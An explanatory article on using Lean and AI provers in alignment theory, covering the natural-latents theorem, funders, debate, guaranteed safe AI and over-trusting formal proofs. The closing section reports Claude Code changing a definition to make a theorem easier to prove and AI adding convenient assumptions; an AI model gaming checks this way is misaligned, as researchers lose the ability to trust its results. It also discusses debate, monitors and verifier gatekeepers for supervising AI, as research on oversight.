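A year later Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to have language models write the proof in Lean. He announced the result in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* in 2026. For any *X* and *Y* with finitely many values, there is a Γ such that for every *V*,

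```
error(Γ) ≤ 1771 · error(V)
```

A constant of 1771 is too large to be very useful, and the failed proof was meant to give 9. But readers used their own AI models to improve it, publishing Lean proofs for 698, then 517, then 96, and finally for a constant below 7. Another reader showed by computer calculation, though not in Lean, that the constant must be above 2.

The check on the original theorem was unusually good because it didn't rely on any AI's reading of the problem. One reader had written the conjecture in Lean by hand before Lorell's post appeared, and later connected Lorell's proof to that statement and ran Comparator on it.

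So far, the result is strong evidence about what provers can do but a small advance for alignment. One of the people who improved the theorem thought it wasn't particularly important for the wider research program and had worked on it mainly as a challenge. Lorell hadn't studied the proof closely and hoped a simpler one would explain why the problem was so hard.

Published cases like this are rare. *From Agents to Axioms*, a 2026 paper, describes a Lean library with 412 theorems and lemmas on statistical learning theory, a neighboring field, but none of them is new. The shortage of examples suggests that hardly anyone made the preparations the 2024 post asked for. It doesn't show that provers are bad at alignment theory, since few people work in the field and those who use AI may publish their proofs in prose.

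### Money for theory

Funders have since become much more ambitious. In 2026 Irving and others founded Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate much of alignment research and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is firm and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a proof can be checked, which is the 2024 post's main argument. Irving's former employer, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a £30 million program for alignment research. One of its funding calls, *Computational Complexity Theory*, asks for formal guarantees and impossibility results about methods of supervising AI.

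Little of this money is specifically for Lean. Resolution intends to use models for informal mathematics and to build in other ways of catching errors. A mathematician asked for between $7,000 and $30,000 to write several alignment theorists' definitions, theorems and conjectures in Lean, which is close to what the 2024 post recommended. The proposal, *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, is listed on the crowdfunding site Manifund with no bids.

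### Nothing to prove yet?

That proposal's author also admits that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, which is a good argument against the proposal. Researchers would like to prove that an AI system is safe, but they have no good mathematical definition of "safe".

A definition can be missing because nobody has formalized it or because people haven't settled what they mean. Every game theory textbook defines a Nash equilibrium, but *lunatic at large's shortform* complained that game theory was almost completely absent from Mathlib. AI can now fill gaps like that one, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed on a much larger scale. A prover can't settle what people mean, however. Mathematicians may choose any axioms they like, as *Agent foundations*, a post on the theory of goal-directed systems, points out, but a theorist who wants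 to understand real AI systems doesn't have that freedom.

Irving agrees that definitions are the hard part, but he is more hopeful about finding them. He says so few people have tried that good ones may be fairly simple. If models can prove or refute each conjecture quickly, people can spend their time adjusting the definitions.

The work on natural latents contains a small example. One reader disliked the fact that Lorell's theorem bounds only the sum of the errors. The reader wanted a Γ that explains the overlap between *X* and *Y* at least as well as *V* does, and is worse only in the other two terms, by at most a constant factor. Another reader asked Claude Opus 5, which found a counterexample:

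- Let *X* be a fair coin flip and *Y* a copy of it that is wrong with probability *q*. Let *V* reveal *X* 1% of the time, at random, and otherwise stay blank.
- *V* leaves 99% of the shared information unexplained. Its other two terms add up to 0.01 · *h*(*q*), where *h*(*q*) is the uncertainty about *X* once you know *Y*.
- If Γ is constant, it leaves 100% unexplained, which is too much. Any other Γ has other terms of at least *h*(*q*), which is 100 times as much as for *V*.
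- If *V* reveals *X* only 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 1,000, so no constant works.

The reader who had wanted the stronger theorem agreed that it was false and started on a weaker version. Irving hopes theorists will work this way, with a person proposing a statement and a model testing it. But neither the counterexample nor a proof could show whether natural latents are the right idea for understanding AI.

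### Theorems about models of AI

Even with a good definition, a theorem about a simplified AI system may not hold for a real one. The theorem about debate, for example, assumes that the honest debater can carry out the whole computation. In experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to give a long, complicated, false argument in which neither debater could find the flaw, so the honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong. Irving says there is still no good solution to this, and that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that any method of having AI supervise stronger AI will keep working.

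Theorists can sometimes repair a mismatch by changing the model. lunatic at large gives the example of a submarine that has to stay watertight at a depth of one kilometer. Theories of debate usually assume a fixed computation, but the obvious choice here is a physics simulation at a resolution of one nanometer, which might take ten thousand years. In the changed model, each debater instead names a resolution beyond which its answer always holds. If one says a centimeter and the other a millimeter, the judge runs the simulation at a millimeter. Both debaters claim their conflicting answers hold at that resolution, so one of them has to be wrong.

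Resolution's founders hope to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then move real training closer to those assumptions. They call their future proofs "toy" and say that even a formal proof will always need experiments beside it. They would also count a proof that some method fails as a success. Proving such failures is a sensible use for provers, because a method that fails even under generous assumptions is a poor one to rely on, and researchers can learn that without a complete theory of neural networks.

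### AI with guaranteed safety

The most ambitious plans for formal proof in AI safety go well beyond toy models. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarizes its three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI's action, a safety specification that describes which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the action against both before the AI may take it. The guarantee can be a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a machine overheats.

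Better provers mainly improve the verifier, and critics have mostly objected to the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that any such proof is about a severely simplified picture of the world. For example, engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that the lander would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software from working. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

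Defenders reply that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. They also want monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two disagree. The verifier then only needs to show that the backup could still recover over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that the main AI will always behave well. AI can also help write the world models.

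These replies are convincing for a power grid or a chemical plant, where physics limits what can happen, but much weaker for an AI that talks to millions of people. A cautious model would have to include every way those people might react, so hardly any message would pass the check. One commenter on the reply to critics thought much of the plan would need AI so capable that the plan would no longer matter.

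The clearest case of alignment researchers planning for less than AI could do is a program based on these ideas that Dalrymple ran at ARIA, a British government research agency. The program planned a competition to fund a team that would develop specialized AI for writing models and proofs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that he canceled the competition shortly before applications closed. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the needed skills anyway.

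In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 plan, Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modeling and verification. The program also gave up on a larger goal, building agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", because international agreement in time now looked less likely. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where the thing to verify is software and critics have less to object to.

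### Trusting a proof too much

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and read too much into a proof because Lean accepted it. It is easy to write a theorem with an impressive name:

```lean
def Aligned {Outcome : Type} (ai human : Outcome → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ x y, human x ≤ human y → ai x ≤ ai y

theorem alignment_is_achievable {Outcome : Type} (human : Outcome → ℝ) :
    Aligned human human := by
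  intro x y h
  exact h
```

In this made-up example, an AI is aligned if it never ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from a person. The theorem is that an AI with exactly the person's values is aligned. Lean accepts the theorem without any axioms about AI, but it doesn't help anyone build such an AI.

Readers can make a similar mistake with real papers. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result from the 1940s. According to the theorem, someone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximizing the average value of some utility function. The paper describes this proof as "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment". Formalizing the theorem is useful, but the theorem doesn't establish which utility function an AI should have, how to give it one, or whether a trained neural network satisfies the axioms.

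This risk is worse in alignment than in number theory. Thousands of mathematicians know what the zeta function is and can spot a bad definition of it. A new definition of "aligned" or "natural latent" may have only a handful of qualified readers, and even they can miss errors. One of the people extending Lorell's theorem to more than two variables checked and approved the Lean statement, but later noticed that it required less of the latent than intended. You were supposed to be able to recover the latent from any one variable, but the statement let you use all but one of them. With two variables these conditions are the same, which probably made the error easy to miss.

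AI systems can introduce such errors themselves. The Manifund proposal describes Claude Code changing a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and a reader of Lorell's post had seen AI add convenient assumptions. The proposal would have a person write every definition and statement, along with small test lemmas that should hold if the definitions are right. AI would write the proofs, and Comparator would check that the definitions and statements still match the human version. This works well when statements are short and proofs are long. Trying it would have cost at most $30,000.

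Irving also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026). He told 80,000 Hours that he worries more about mistakes in automated alignment research than in other AI research. When developers err in trying to make a model more capable, he said, they usually get a weak model, notice, and fix the mistake. But an alignment mistake may stay hidden until the model is powerful enough to do serious harm, and by then it may be too late to fix.
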